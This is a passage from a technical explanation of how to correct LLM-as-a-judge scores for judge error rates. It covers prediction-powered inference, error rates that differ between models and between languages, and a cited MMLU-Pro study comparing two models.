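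A judge that accepts right answers at a rate of 0.893 and rejects wrong ones at a rate of 0.75 makes mistakes that balance out when 70% of answers are right. Suppose an evaluator labels a sample with that share of right answers, then uses the judge on harder questions, where the model gets only 50% right. The judge accepts 57.1% of the answers. Prediction-powered inference adds a correction of zero and gives 57.1%, while the error-rate formula gives (0.571 + 0.75 − 1)/0.643 = 50%.

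Neither method works if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the new questions than on the labelled ones. If people label only short answers because these are quicker to read, and the judge is better at spotting errors in short answers, the judge's estimated TNR will be too high. A larger sample of short answers would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Evaluators should therefore choose which answers to label at random from those they want to score.

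### Error rates that differ between models

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so reusing the rates measured on one model's answers can distort another model's corrected score. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 96% of right answers from each. It rejects 25% of A's wrong answers but 35% of B's, perhaps because A's mistakes sound more convincing. B's observed score is 86.7%. With A's error rates, the formula corrects this to (0.867 + 0.25 − 1)/0.21 = 55.7%, so B seems 14 points worse than A even though they are equally accurate. Self-preference would have a similar effect.

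Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers were known. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points:

| Judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Shared error rates | *PPI++* with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
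| Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its confidence intervals excluded zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. The judges could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4. For Qwen's answers, J was 0.38 for Mistral Large and 0.53 for Gemma 4.

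Separate labels for each model gave the right winner but overstated its lead. The weighted method gives little weight to a poor judge's scores, so the overstatement may have come from labelled questions that happened to favour Gemma 3.

Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, TNR and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J between models. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing them can be unsafe even without one. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and J did not differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Checking for a difference also requires labels for every model, so sharing error rates saves much less labeling than intended.

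### Differences between cultures and missing qualities

Error rates can also differ between languages and cultures. Suppose half of a benchmark is in English, where a judge's average score is accurate, and half is in Japanese, where it is ten points too high. A correction based on a random sample of the whole benchmark lowers every score by about five points. The overall average is then right, but the English average is about five points too low and the Japanese average is still about five points too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model in Japan needs a correction based on Japanese answers labeled by people who can judge them.

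Even a perfect correction only estimates the average score the human labellers would have given. It does not show which individual verdicts were wrong, and it can't account for qualities that the labellers missed or that the labelling form left out. For example, if an evaluator had used only the cultural errors that the native speakers in *JuICE* found unaided, many flawed passages would have counted as sound in the corrected score.

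The confidence interval doesn't account for faults that the human labellers miss, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't reduce this error. An evaluator who suspects such faults can have specialists or local readers re-examine a random sample of the answers that the first labellers accepted. If they find many faults, the evaluator needs to have the answers labelled again with better instructions before using the labels to correct a judge.
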